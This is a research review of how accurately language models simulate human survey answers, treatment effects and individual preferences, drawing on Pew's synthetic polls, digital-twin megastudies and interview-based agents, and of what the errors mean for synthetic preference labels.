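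Li and Ji also rewrote three of the exercises, and the results complicate their explanation. In one rewrite, the scientists agreed that climate change came mainly from natural cycles instead of human activity. This reduced GPT-4o-mini's overestimate of the effect on belief by 4.5 points and on policy support by 3.7, as one would expect if the model responds to the message's content. The estimated effects on tree planting also changed, but in no consistent direction across the rewrites. If the model had simply derived behavior from belief, the effects on tree planting should have moved with the effects on belief. The theory-of-values prompt is also hard to reconcile with the explanation, because it produced by far the strongest link between belief and action but also the most accurate effects overall.

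Li and Ji warned the model that behaviour often changes less than attitudes, but this did not reliably reduce its error on tree planting. The error fell by 2.1 points for the scientific-consensus message, barely changed for a message about social norms, and rose by 8.1 points for an exercise about one's future self. Telling the model to infer attitudes and behaviour separately increased the error for all three. Li and Ji accept that the tight link between attitudes and behaviour in the models' answers explains only part of the problem, and that the models seem not to capture how a particular exercise changes what people do.

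The human experiment suggests that the models may be missing the effect of time. Vlasceanu and colleagues found that the exercises that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, and they suspect that participants had limited time to give. When they adjusted for time in an exploratory analysis, five exercises increased planting. A model that receives the text of an exercise doesn't have less time for tree planting afterward.

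The treatment may also have changed details that the prompt left open, as happened in Gui and Toubia's grocery study. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Intervention* that these details can include characteristics of the simulated person, so the treatment and control groups become different populations. For example, a model given the letter-writing exercise might imagine more parents. Lin and colleagues suggest checking for this with a question that the treatment could not affect, such as whether the person has children. If the simulated answers differ between conditions, the simulated people have changed along with the treatment. The researchers found that specifying the relevant characteristics in the persona substantially reduced the problem.

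Simulations also overstate the link between attitudes and behaviour outside climate research. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, found that they exaggerate how closely believing misinformation goes with sharing it. Across 20 datasets, *SimBench* (2025) found that models simulated stated opinions best and did worse on choices, such as those between gambles.

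Preference labels derived from people's opinions may therefore be wrong. If a user says in a survey that they care a lot about accuracy, a simulated version of that user may nearly always pick the carefully sourced answer, while the real user often takes the short one because it's quicker to read. The label would then be wrong even if the survey answer was sincere. The gap between opinions and behavior is probably smaller for a choice between two answers on a screen than for a tedious task, because the choice takes less effort. But the correlation of 0.11 shows that the gap can be large, and a developer would need to observe real choices to know how large it is in their case.

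### Headlines, group discussions and newer models

Li and Ji used small, cheap models that are no longer current, and they leave open whether larger or newer ones would do better. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) includes a more recent one. In that study, 522 human participants rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and 244 of them also saw an AI-generated accuracy label for each headline. The models got the same headlines and labels, with a persona that included the participant's political affiliation.

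| | Variation in ratings due to the label | Variation due to the label working differently by political affiliation | Extra points for own side's headlines over the other side's |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | Negligible | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.8% | 1.1% | About 0 |

The label raised people's ratings on average, and all three models reproduced that direction but differed on nearly everything else. Relative to the spread of its ratings, Llama's response to the label was about eight times the human one and did not depend on whose side a headline favoured. Gemma's average effect was too small and depended too much on politics. GPT-5.2's results were close to people's on most measures, so the choice of model matters. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) likewise found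 significant differences from matched human participants for some models but not others.

Hoq and Weninger tested one experiment with one way of writing the prompt, and did not check individual answers. The task may also suit a language model unusually well, because the treatment only adds a few words on the screen. The human effect was so small that a model could come close to it even if the treatment hardly changed its answers.

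*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) examines that last problem by checking whether a forecast of exactly zero would pass the same test as the simulation. It uses 156 effects that the original researchers had expected, taken from the archive of 70 survey experiments that GPT-4 had predicted. GPT-4's predictions passed in 58 cases, meaning that they matched the human effects to within 0.20 standard deviations, allowing for uncertainty. The zero forecast would have passed in 72. GPT-4's predictions still contained some information about the effects, since they passed in 16 cases where the zero forecast failed, compared with the 1.6 expected from a model that ignored the treatments. Correcting GPT-4's inflated effect sizes raised its passes to 76.

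Shao and colleagues also tested a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on two experiments that told people how widely others support climate action. The average effects on people's intentions to speak up or act were close to zero. Sonnet's were too, so it passed on both, but the zero forecast would also have passed. Beliefs about what other people think provided a more informative test, because the message did change them. Among 3,987 Americans, it shifted these beliefs by 0.351 standard deviations, compared with 0.065 for Sonnet's simulated participants. The people who had most underestimated public support changed their minds most, and Sonnet's simulated participants also showed this pattern. However, their overall response was too small, whereas older models usually produce inflated effects.

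In a third experiment, groups of five people discussed a problem for which each member held some of the facts. An AI facilitator led them to mention 2.9 more facts out of 30, but Sonnet's simulated groups gained only 1.0. The simulated groups could not have matched the human gain because their control level was unrealistically high. They mentioned 27.2 facts on average without a facilitator, which left only 2.8 to add.

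Of the tests of newer models, these discussions come closest to measuring behavior, but they consist of talk, which language models produce readily. Neither Hoq and Weninger nor Shao and colleagues repeated the tree-planting comparison, so their results don't show whether a stronger model would predict when people stop doing a tedious task for a cause they believe in.

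## Pew's synthetic polls of 2026: the level and spread of opinion

A preference label depends on the level of opinion rather than on a treatment effect, and opinion polls measure that level directly. In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, tested whether language models can reproduce the levels its polls find. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compares three of Pew's polls with synthetic versions in which a model answered for every respondent.

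Pew Research Center used three survey waves from its American Trends Panel, a nationally representative panel of randomly selected US adults. The waves included 6,700 people in January 2026, 3,398 in March and 4,981 in April. Each person had a digital twin, a simulated participant built from extensive data about that person and meant to answer as they would. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the twins' answers in all three waves, and GPT-5.1 generated them in a second run of the January wave.

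### What the twins were told, and how Pew measured error

Each twin was based on a profile far more detailed than the short backstories that Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3. The profile covered the usual demographics, county of residence, religious attendance, ideology and how the person voted in 2022 and 2024. It also included 71 variables from a 2025 survey about political values, such as whether the person thinks most people can be trusted. GPT-5.1 then wrote an "expert reflection" on each profile, pointing out things the person had not stated outright.

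Pew Research Center's *Appendix A* (2026) gives the full prompt. The prompt told the model that it had no encyclopedic memory, that the person it was playing could realistically be ignorant of or mistaken about some topics, and that people with the same profile may answer differently. Pew gave the model one question at a time, along with its earlier answers, in the same order and language as for the real person.

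Pew wanted recent surveys because opinion can shift with the news, and it started the March and April replications the day after the human surveys closed. Because the surveys were recent, it is also very unlikely that either model had seen the results in training. Pew ran the January replications some weeks late because it used that wave to try out different set-ups. This could have made the January result look better than it should have, but the error in April was practically the same.

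The error measure is one that Pew Research Center (2023) had earlier used to compare surveys with official figures. For each answer option, take the gap between the human and the synthetic share and ignore its sign. The average gap over the options is the question's error, and the average over questions is the wave's. Here is the calculation for a January question on abortion, in percentages, with an even split added for comparison:

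| | Legal in all cases | Legal in most | Illegal in most | Illegal in all | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 23 | 37 | 28 | 11 | |
| Opus 4.6 twins | 13 | 49 | 37 | 0 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.1 twins | 16 | 32 | 49 | 4 | 10.0 |
| A quarter in each option | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 7.8 |

Opus and GPT-5.1 have almost the same error on this question, but only Opus puts the majority on the right side. Splitting the answers evenly would have produced a smaller error than either model. Pew chose this question as an example of failure, and Opus is more accurate than an even split on others, such as how many hours people sleep.

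An average error also sounds smaller than it is. On a question with four options, an average error of 12 points means that 24% of the twins would have to switch answers for the totals to match, because each misplaced answer makes one option's share too large and another's too small.

### Twelve points on average, and more for some groups

Opus's error was 11.3 points in January, 14.7 in March and 11.2 in April, an average of 12.4, which Pew rounds to 12. Sampling can't explain much of this error, because Pew compared the twins' answers with those of the people they stood in for, and weighted both sets.

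The March wave probably had the worst results because it contained many factual questions. In Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026), people answered 13 such questions correctly about half the time and the twins about 80% of the time. Asked which of several things the First Amendment guarantees, 52% of people and 98% of twins picked freedom of the press. The instruction to be realistically ignorant had a limited effect, and twins who did not give the right answer nearly always said they were not sure instead of choosing a wrong one.

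Pew Research Center also computed the error within groups:

| Group | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Republicans and Republican leaners | 16.1 |
| Democrats and Democratic leaners | 13.6 |
| Black adults | 15.1 |
| Hispanic adults | 13.9 |
| Asian adults | 13.5 |
| White adults | 12.5 |
| High school or less | 13.6 |
| Some college | 12.7 |
| College graduates | 11.9 |

The twins also did especially badly for people who rarely or never use the internet. Their error is larger for each party than for the population as a whole because opposite errors cancel in the total. When Pew asked in April whether the US was doing enough to prevent civilian casualties in Iran, the twins' total was 10 points too high, which hid that they were 9 points too low among Democrats and 29 points too high among Republicans.

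Some of the subgroup errors look like stereotypes. In the March survey, 42% of Hispanic adults said they were at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup, compared with 97% of their twins. Among everyone else, 25% of adults and 22% of twins said so. The gap between the two groups was 17 points among real respondents and 75 points among the twins. The twins also overstated the share of Hispanic adults who think it extremely important that schools teach Spanish, which was 72% among the twins and 32% among the adults themselves.

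Differences between the parties also grew. The gap between Republicans and Democrats in favourable views of Israel was 41 points among real people but 73 points among their twins. Synthetic polls don't always exaggerate differences, though. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, a test by a firm that sells human panels, synthetic forecasts for 14 races understated demographic differences and missed the margin by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages. The demographic differences may have shrunk because Verasight asked its model for the probability of each vote instead of a single answer.

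### Answers that no twin gave

The twins' answers put the share of Americans who think China benefits more than the US from trade between the two countries at 98%, compared with 42% among human respondents. The twins' answers therefore capture almost none of the 10% who think the US benefits more, the 24% who think both benefit equally and the 19% who aren't sure.

Pew Research Center found this narrowing throughout the surveys. In the synthetic polls, 47% of questions had at least one answer option that no twin chose, which never happened in the three human surveys. On 66% of questions, there was at least one option that fewer than 1% of twins chose, compared with 1% of questions among people. On opinion questions that offered "not sure", people chose it 16% of the time and twins 4%.

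A model can lose less common answers even when its guess about each person is sensible. Suppose people with the same profile split 60–40 on a question, and nothing in the profile shows who is on which side. Giving everyone the majority answer matches 60% of them, but removes the minority answer from the totals. Drawing answers at random in 60–40 proportion would get the totals right but match only 52% of people (0.6² + 0.4²). Telling the model that people with the same profile may differ helps little, because it answers for one person at a time, without information about how many others have already been given the common answer.

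Pew acknowledges that models are generally more accurate when asked directly for a whole population's percentages. It used twins because they allow breakdowns by any group and show where a model goes wrong. A language model could therefore get closer than twelve points on the totals, but preference labels are usually produced one at a time, which makes them more like the twins' answers than like a direct estimate.

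The same narrowing occurs outside politics and in data that recent events could not have made obsolete. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010 in which people said whether they would buy instant noodles under various promotions, which brand they would choose and how many packs. Several models predicted brand choices well, including how the brands' shares changed between promotions. But four of the ten models never gave "no purchase" as an answer under any promotion, although about 5% of people did. For the number of packs, the pooled human answers, used as the prediction for every promotion, came closer to the human spread than any model did, and the best model was more than twice as far away. *Synthetic replacements for human survey data* (Bisbee and colleagues, 2024) had already found that ChatGPT personas came close to average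 American opinion but got its distribution wrong.

For preferences, this means that labels can be right about the majority and still leave out a minority. Opus put support for legal abortion at 62%, compared with 60% among humans, but the 11% of adults who want it illegal in all cases disappeared. If the same thing happened with answers to a medical question, and 11% of users wanted every risk spelled out, the labels would contain no trace of that preference. An assistant trained on those labels would not learn from them to offer the longer version or to ask whether a user wants it.

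Exaggerated majorities also distort what a reward model learns. Under the usual formula, if one response is chosen over another in a share p of labels, the fitted difference between their scores is ln(p/(1 − p)). Among Republicans, 58% of people and 95% of twins view Israel favourably. If these were the values of p, the score difference would be 0.32 with the human labels and 2.94, about nine times as large, with the synthetic ones.

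### News, answer scales and the choice of model

President Trump's approval rating is the clearest candidate for an error caused by events after training. In Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026), 37% of adults approved of his performance in January and 34% in April. The twins gave 46% both times, close to the 47% that Pew had measured at the start of his term. Old information seems to explain part of this error, but it can't explain all of it, because approval among Republican twins was 88%, higher than the 84% among real Republicans even at the start of the term.

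The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, so the model had to infer opinion about it from older attitudes. Its estimate for Democrats matched the real poll, with 9% approving of the strikes, but its estimate for Republicans was 93% when the real figure was 67%. The model lacked news of the war when answering for either party, so the Republican error must also involve an assumption that partisans back their president.

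The twins were no more accurate overall on the more than 120 questions in the three waves that Pew had asked before. The average error on these questions was also 12 points, regardless of how much opinion had changed. No news event explains why 69% of twins but only 39% of people reported sleeping five to six hours a night. Pew concludes that misses were especially common on questions about circumstances that arose after the model's knowledge ended, but also occurred elsewhere.

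Some of the error comes from how a model uses the answer scale. Opus tended towards middle options such as "somewhat", and GPT-5.1 towards the ends. One way to see how much this matters is to merge the two positive options and the two negative ones, which removes any error of intensity. The table gives the share of twins who would have to change their answer for the totals to match, calculated from Pew's figures:

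| Question | Four options | Merged into two |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion, Opus | 21% | 2% |
| Abortion, GPT-5.1 | 20% | 13% |
| Trump keeps his promises, Opus | 49% | 15% |
| Trump stands up for what he believes in, Opus | 35% | 35% |

Nearly all of Opus's error on abortion was about intensity. None of the error on whether Trump stands up for his beliefs was about intensity, because every twin said he does, compared with only 65% of people. Merging answer options is therefore worth trying when a developer needs only the direction of a preference, but it corrects the error on some questions and leaves it unchanged on others.

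The January wave gives the best evidence about errors that belong to a particular model, because both models answered the same questions for the same people. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) puts the overall error at 11.4 points for Opus and 13.3 for GPT-5.1. That small difference conceals very different populations:

| View | People | Opus | GPT-5.1 |
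|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the US | 69% | 70% | 100% |
| The country's big issues have clear solutions | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| Republicans in Congress are obliged to support Trump's policies (Republicans only) | 38% | 19% | 73% |

Pew Research Center's *Different models get different questions correct* lists 23 questions from this wave that at least one of the models answered with an error of 5 points or less. They range from whether respondents have a retirement account to whether immigration officers may hide their faces. Pew found no topic or type of question on which one model was reliably better, so a developer couldn't know in advance which model to use for a new question.

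The list also weakens the argument that news events caused the errors. It includes Trump's approval and the officers' face coverings, on which Opus was off by 9 and 21 points, so GPT-5.1 must have been the model that came close. GPT-5.1 is the older model, so its training data can't have included more about that winter's immigration raids. However, it may have come close for poor reasons, since it still overestimated Trump's approval among his own voters by 13 points.

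The cause is harder to identify when both models made the same mistake. In both models' answers, nearly every simulated American was worried about the price of gasoline, compared with 68% of real Americans. Similar training data may explain this, but both models also received the same profiles and the same reflections on them, written by GPT-5.1. A reflection that describes what a person of a certain age or background is likely to think could itself produce a stereotyped answer. Both models also ran on a low reasoning setting, though more reasoning might not have helped. In the noodle experiment, prompting models to reason before answering moved their answers further from the human distribution.

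## Interview agents and digital twins: predicting particular people

Pew's error measure compares totals, so it would not detect an error if two digital twins swapped answers. A personalised preference label has to be right about one person. To test a simulation for this use, researchers have to compare each simulated answer with the real person's, and they also need to know how often people give the same answer when asked twice.

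### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans

The most encouraging results come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours, following a script on life history, family, work, health, money and politics. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. They filled in a personality questionnaire, played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a model the interview transcript and told it to answer as that person.

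On the 150 GSS questions that counted towards the score, participants repeated their own answer 79.5% of the time. Park and colleagues use this test-retest consistency as the standard for a good simulation:

normalised score = agreement between simulation and person ÷ agreement between the person's first and second answers

The first version of the study used GPT-4o and reported a score of 85%. The latest version leaves out 27 questions that overlapped with the interview and gives 83% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus 5.5. These are not the shares of answers that the models got right. Opus matched 69.4% of people's answers, and 69.4 ÷ 79.5 is about 87%. (The reported 88% is slightly higher, probably because the researchers took the ratio for each person before averaging.)

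The score also has a high baseline, because giving every participant the sample's most common answer to each question matches 59.3% of answers. The last column of this table, calculated from the study's figures, gives each method's score on a scale where 0% means no better than the most common answer and 100% means as accurate as people are at repeating their own earlier answers.

| Prediction (Claude Opus 5.5 for the simulations) | Answers matched | Divided by 79.5% | Progress from most common answer to retest |
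|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% | |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

So a simulation can get most of a score in the eighties without any information about the person, and the demographic personas common in this field hardly improve on that. Interviews clearly improved on it, and they didn't have to be long. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, the simulation still matched 67.1% of answers. They estimated that participants directly stated the answer to about one in ten questions during the interview and gave a basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being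 a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

A model's accuracy can exceed people's test-retest consistency. Someone who gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time will agree with themselves 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always gave their usual answer would be right 80% of the time. A normalised score of 100% therefore means that the model predicts people as well as a single earlier answer does, and a better model could score higher.

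Interviews didn't improve predictions in the games, in which participants decided how much money to keep, share or risk. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for simulations based on demographics and 0.29 for those based on both interviews and surveys. Predicting each game's average for every participant gave an error of 0.28. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show what people value but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. This resembles the gap between climate attitudes and tree planting.

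Better predictions of individuals did not produce accurate treatment effects either. Across the five experiments, the median ratio of simulated to human effects was 8.2 with demographic personas and 4.9 with interviews and surveys. The richer simulations correctly showed no significant effect in the one experiment where people showed none. But they also produced 12 differences in treatment effects between groups, such as men and women, and 11 of these did not appear among the participants. Some of the 11 may be real differences that the human sample was too small to detect.

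### Nineteen studies with digital twins

The GSS is decades old, so any language model's training data includes a lot of text about it. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested simulated individuals on a wider range of material, much of it new. The study came mainly from Columbia Business School and appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026 as *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*.

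Peng and colleagues built their digital twins from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset by Toubia and colleagues (2025) in which 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions in four sittings. More than half the questions come from personality tests. The rest cover demographics, reasoning ability, economic preferences, well-known experiments on biases, and willingness to buy products at various prices. Peng and colleagues put all of a person's answers into the prompt, about 128,000 characters, and had GPT-4.1 answer as that person. The co-authors contributed 19 preregistered studies on subjects such as privacy, luxury goods, news and hiring, with 164 outcomes in total. Members of the original panel also took the studies, so each twin's answers could be compared with those of the person it was based on.

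On outcomes with a fixed scale, accuracy meant closeness:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between twin's and person's answer ÷ length of the scale)

The twins scored 74.8%, while answers drawn at random scored 62.9%. Random answers score this high because two points on a scale are seldom at opposite ends. If people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, a model that always chose the midpoint would score 75%. Twins given only 14 demographic facts about each person were about as accurate as twins given all 500 answers, and the difference was not statistically significant.

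For each outcome, Peng and colleagues also correlated the twins' answers with their humans' answers across people, to see whether people who answered higher than others had twins who did too. The average correlation was 0.197. If the two sets of answers were jointly normal, the twins would put two randomly chosen people in the right order 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, and it was higher with detailed personas. For one question, about feeling a lack of control, it rose from 0.11 with demographics to 0.56 with the full persona, although accuracy only rose from 89% to 91%. A standard machine-learning model needed about 180 people's answers to the new question to match the twins' correlation. Detailed personas did not improve the estimated population averages, which were off by about a third of a standard deviation.

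The published version names five distortions, which Park and colleagues summarise:

- **Insufficient individuation**: twins' answers stay close to what the model would say without a persona and vary too little between people.
- **Stereotyping**: a twin's answers are closer to those of a twin built from demographics alone than to the person's own.
- **Representation bias**: accuracy differs between groups. In the preprint it was higher for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate politics and religious attendance.
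- **Ideological biases**: the answers lean in particular directions, such as towards favourable views of people and of technology.
- **Hyper-rationality**: twins answer more knowledgeably and rationally than people do.

### Splitting an answer into its parts

How can a twin be 75% accurate and yet barely tell people apart? Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, answer this by splitting each answer in three steps:

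1. answer = item mean + individual deviation
2. individual deviation = stable signal + noise
3. stable signal = general tendency + question-specific preference

The item mean is the average human answer to a question. The stable signal is the part of a person's deviation from that mean that recurs when researchers ask again, and noise is the rest. A general tendency affects all of a person's answers, such as rating everything a little higher than others do. A question-specific preference is the rest of the stable signal, such as being much more willing than most people to ride in a driverless taxi.

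Here is a made-up example with three people and three questions, answered once on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Question | Ana | Ben | Cal | Item mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should recycling be compulsory? | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Can you trust most people? | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Would you ride in a driverless taxi? | 30 | 15 | 45 | 30 |

A model can score well on both accuracy and correlation while giving everyone identical answers. Suppose it predicts the item mean for all three people. Its errors are 10, 0 and 10 points on the first question, 10, 0 and 10 on the second, and 0, 15 and 15 on the third. They average 7.8, so the model is 92% accurate. Its three predictions also correlate with each person's three answers at between 0.87 and 0.99, because everybody is keener on recycling than on driverless taxis.

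A second model might get every difference between Ana, Ben and Cal exactly right but place all its answers 12 points too high. Its accuracy would be only 88%. A developer who chose between the two models by accuracy would pick the first, which can't distinguish its users.

Cal's deviations from the item means are −10, +10 and +15. Their average, +5, is his general tendency, which leaves −15, +5 and +10 as his question-specific preferences. We can't tell from a single set of answers how much of this is noise.

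Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used model predictions in place of people. Only six compared those predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of the six reported how well the item mean would have predicted those answers. So Ahn and colleagues made that comparison on four public datasets. The last column of the table gives the squared correlation between predicted and actual deviations, which is the share of the variance in people's deviations that the model explains.

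| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Variance in deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| 2016 election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| 40 experiments not used in training | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

The item mean was more accurate than the model every time. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the item mean comes from other people's answers to the same question, which the models did not have. A model can also be less accurate because it misjudges the average, as in the example above, even if it predicts some of the differences between individuals. The last column is better evidence because it is mostly unaffected by errors in the average, and it shows that the models predicted little of how each person differed from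 others.

The megastudy's predictions did contain some information about particular people. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned them to the wrong people 10,000 times, the explained share never exceeded 0.04%. The higher figure for the election survey, which uses Argyle and colleagues' GPT-3 predictions, probably reflects how well a voter's party and ideology predict the four political attitudes tested.

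### How much of the difference between people is predictable

Low figures would be excusable if people's deviations were mostly noise. Twin-2K-500 can settle this because its last wave repeated earlier questions after about four weeks. If noise is independent on the two occasions, then

correlation between first and second deviations = variance of stable signal ÷ (variance of stable signal + variance of noise)

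The correlation was 0.612, so 61.2% of the variance in deviations is stable, and no model could be expected to explain more than that. The twins explained 5.3%, about 9% of that maximum.

The stable 61.2% consists of 6.4 percentage points of general tendency and 54.8 of question-specific preference. The model recovered about a third of the general tendency but only about a tenth of the question-specific part. A person's own earlier answer recovered 58% of the question-specific part, so much of that part was predictable. The earlier answer did not recover the rest because that answer also contained noise.

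Some of the 54.8 points may not reflect preference, because people who remember their first answer, or misread a question the same way twice, also look stable. But Ahn and colleagues would have to be wrong by a very large amount for the share to be most of it rather than a tenth.

Personalised labels depend entirely on this question-specific part for whatever makes them personal. If somebody rates two AI responses, A and B, the difference between the ratings is

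rating of A − rating of B = difference in item means + difference in question-specific preferences + noise

A person's general tendency to rate high or low shifts both ratings equally, so it cancels out when the two are compared, just as an equal error in two experimental conditions does. Suppose response A averages 62 and response B averages 58, and people's question-specific preferences for each response vary independently and normally with a standard deviation of 15. More than 40% of people would then prefer B. A digital twin that predicts only the average ratings, even perfectly, would wrongly label all of these people as preferring A.

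### Richer personas, newer models and fine-tuning

In the megastudy, the model explained 0.1% of the variance in deviations with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record. Going from 14 answers to 500 doubled the share, but it remained small. Asking the model to reason first did not help, and neither did replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, DeepSeek or two versions of Gemini, which explained between 2.2% and 3.4%.

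The language models' predictions are weak partly because of how the models use the personas. A simple regression on the same records explained 9.0% of the variance in the megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models. The regression had the advantage of being fitted to other participants' answers to each question, so it could give more weight to the parts of the record that mattered. But even 15.4% is only a quarter of the 61.2% of the variance that is stable, which suggests that the records lack much of the necessary information.

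Ahn and colleagues also compared two models before and after other researchers had fine-tuned them on human answers:

| | Megastudy, before | Megastudy, after | Twin-2K-500, before | Twin-2K-500, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-specific preference recovered (points of variance) | 4.3 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Correlation between model's and people's item means | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

Fine-tuning widened the spread of the megastudy twins' answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%. This largely corrected the narrowing that Pew saw in its polls, but fine-tuning also made the twins worse at predicting both the average answer and individuals' answers. Someone who looked only at the spread would conclude that the fine-tuned twins were more like people.

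Another problem is that fine-tuning on experiments may not improve predictions for new ones. One model that Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned this way explained 7.6% of the variance in deviations for studies in its training data but 0.7% for studies it had not seen. GPT-4o mini, without this fine-tuning, explained 1.8% for the unseen studies, and another fine-tuned version only matched it.

Park and colleagues had more success. Fine-tuning an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, raised its matches on the GSS from 69.0% to 75.2%, above Opus. However, the model had trained on other participants' answers to the same questions it was tested on. Researchers can collect such answers by surveying a sample of people first and predicting the rest, but two newly written AI responses have no earlier judgments to train on. The fine-tuned model also needed the interviews and survey answers, since it matched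 only 62.2% with demographics alone.

### Support for policies, and politics in general

Twin-2K-500's ten questions about whether participants supported particular policies are an important exception. On these, the twins recovered question-specific preferences amounting to 13.4% of the variance in deviations, compared with 0.4% on 29 questions unconnected with that task. People's question-specific preferences were about equally strong in both sets, at 55.7% and 49.7% of the variance, so the twins recovered roughly 24% of them on the policy questions and less than 1% on the other 29.

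Peng and colleagues, however, list politics among the domains where twins did worse. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because recovering 24% is good only compared with recovering almost nothing, and it leaves three quarters of people's particular views on policies unexplained.

The domains are also not the same. Party and ideology are in the persona, and both bear directly on whether somebody supports a policy. They probably help less with other political questions, such as how a person reacts to a particular news story. Park and colleagues found something similar in the GSS. The figures below measure agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

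| Questions | Demographics | Interview | Interview and survey | People's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and votes | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Facts and behaviours | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

A few demographic facts, including party and ideology, were twice as useful for political questions as for factual ones. But the simulations built from interviews still matched people much less closely on politics. A short persona can therefore help most on political questions even though the simulations fail to predict a good deal of individual opinion there.

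Exaggerated party differences, like those of Pew's twins on Israel, could also contribute, because they reduce accuracy without necessarily reducing a correlation. Differences in subject matter seem more likely to be the main cause, since the persona's party label is directly relevant to policy support. The megastudy's data are public, so someone could check this by separating its questions about policy support from its other political questions.

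### Whether interviews escape the problem

Ahn and colleagues discuss the first version of Park and colleagues' interview study but did not test its data. Park and colleagues could reply that the failure of twins built largely from personality tests is weak evidence about agents built from interviews, in which people describe their own lives and opinions. The latest version of their study also includes several comparisons of the kind Ahn and colleagues want.

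The simulation based on interviews and surveys scored 13.5 points higher than predicting the most common answer for everyone. For 200 participants, the researchers also had Opus estimate the probability of each answer, and compared its forecasts with a baseline that used the sample's own distribution of answers for everyone. Opus's squared error was 28% lower than the baseline's with interviews and surveys, 21% lower with interviews alone, and only 3% lower with demographics. A forecast that ignored the individual could not have achieved the 28% or 21% reduction.

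They also tested individuation and stereotyping. Simulations built from demographics agreed with a no-persona simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time, much as in the megastudy. When simulations used interviews and surveys, agreement was 64% with the no-persona simulation and 73% with the person, so they were closer to the person than to the model's default. They were also slightly closer to the person than to the demographic stereotype. Hyper-rationality in the games did not decrease.

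The most useful figures for the dispute are correlations across people, question by question. Dividing the squared correlation by the retest correlation gives the share of stable differences that a simulation explains, which is the same calculation that produced 9% for Twin-2K-500. Applied to the simulations from interviews alone, it gives:

| Questions | People's retest correlation | Simulation's correlation | Stable differences explained |
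|---|---|---|---|
| GSS, ordered answers | 0.76 | 0.57 | 43% |
| GSS, yes or no | 0.88 | 0.65 | 48% |
| Personality traits | 0.86 | 0.56 | 36% |
| Economic games | 0.44 | 0.11 | 3% |
| Twin-2K-500 twins, for comparison | 0.61 | 0.23 | 9% |

On the GSS, interviews seem to have captured about five times as much as the Twin-2K-500 personas did. The comparison is rough because the GSS rows use latent correlations, which estimate how strongly answers would be related on a continuous scale instead of a few categories, and are usually higher than ordinary correlations. The GSS rows are also averages over many questions, including some about facts, such as employment, that a life story easily reveals.

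The row for the games makes it hard to credit the interview method itself, because the same transcripts and model explained almost nothing there. Park and colleagues also report a different correlation of 0.48 for the games, but they computed it across the five games for each person. Like the item mean in the example with Ana, Ben and Cal, a simulation can do well on that measure by predicting which games lead people to hand over more money.

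Both studies fit the simpler explanation that a model predicts a person's answer when the persona contains something relevant to the question. The interview script and the GSS both cover work, religion, health and politics. The Twin-2K-500 records include party and ideology, and the twins built from them did best at predicting policy support. The choice of model also matters, since GPT-4o's match rate on GSS answers was four percentage points lower than Opus's with the same interviews, but the twins in the megastudy still predicted poorly with newer models.

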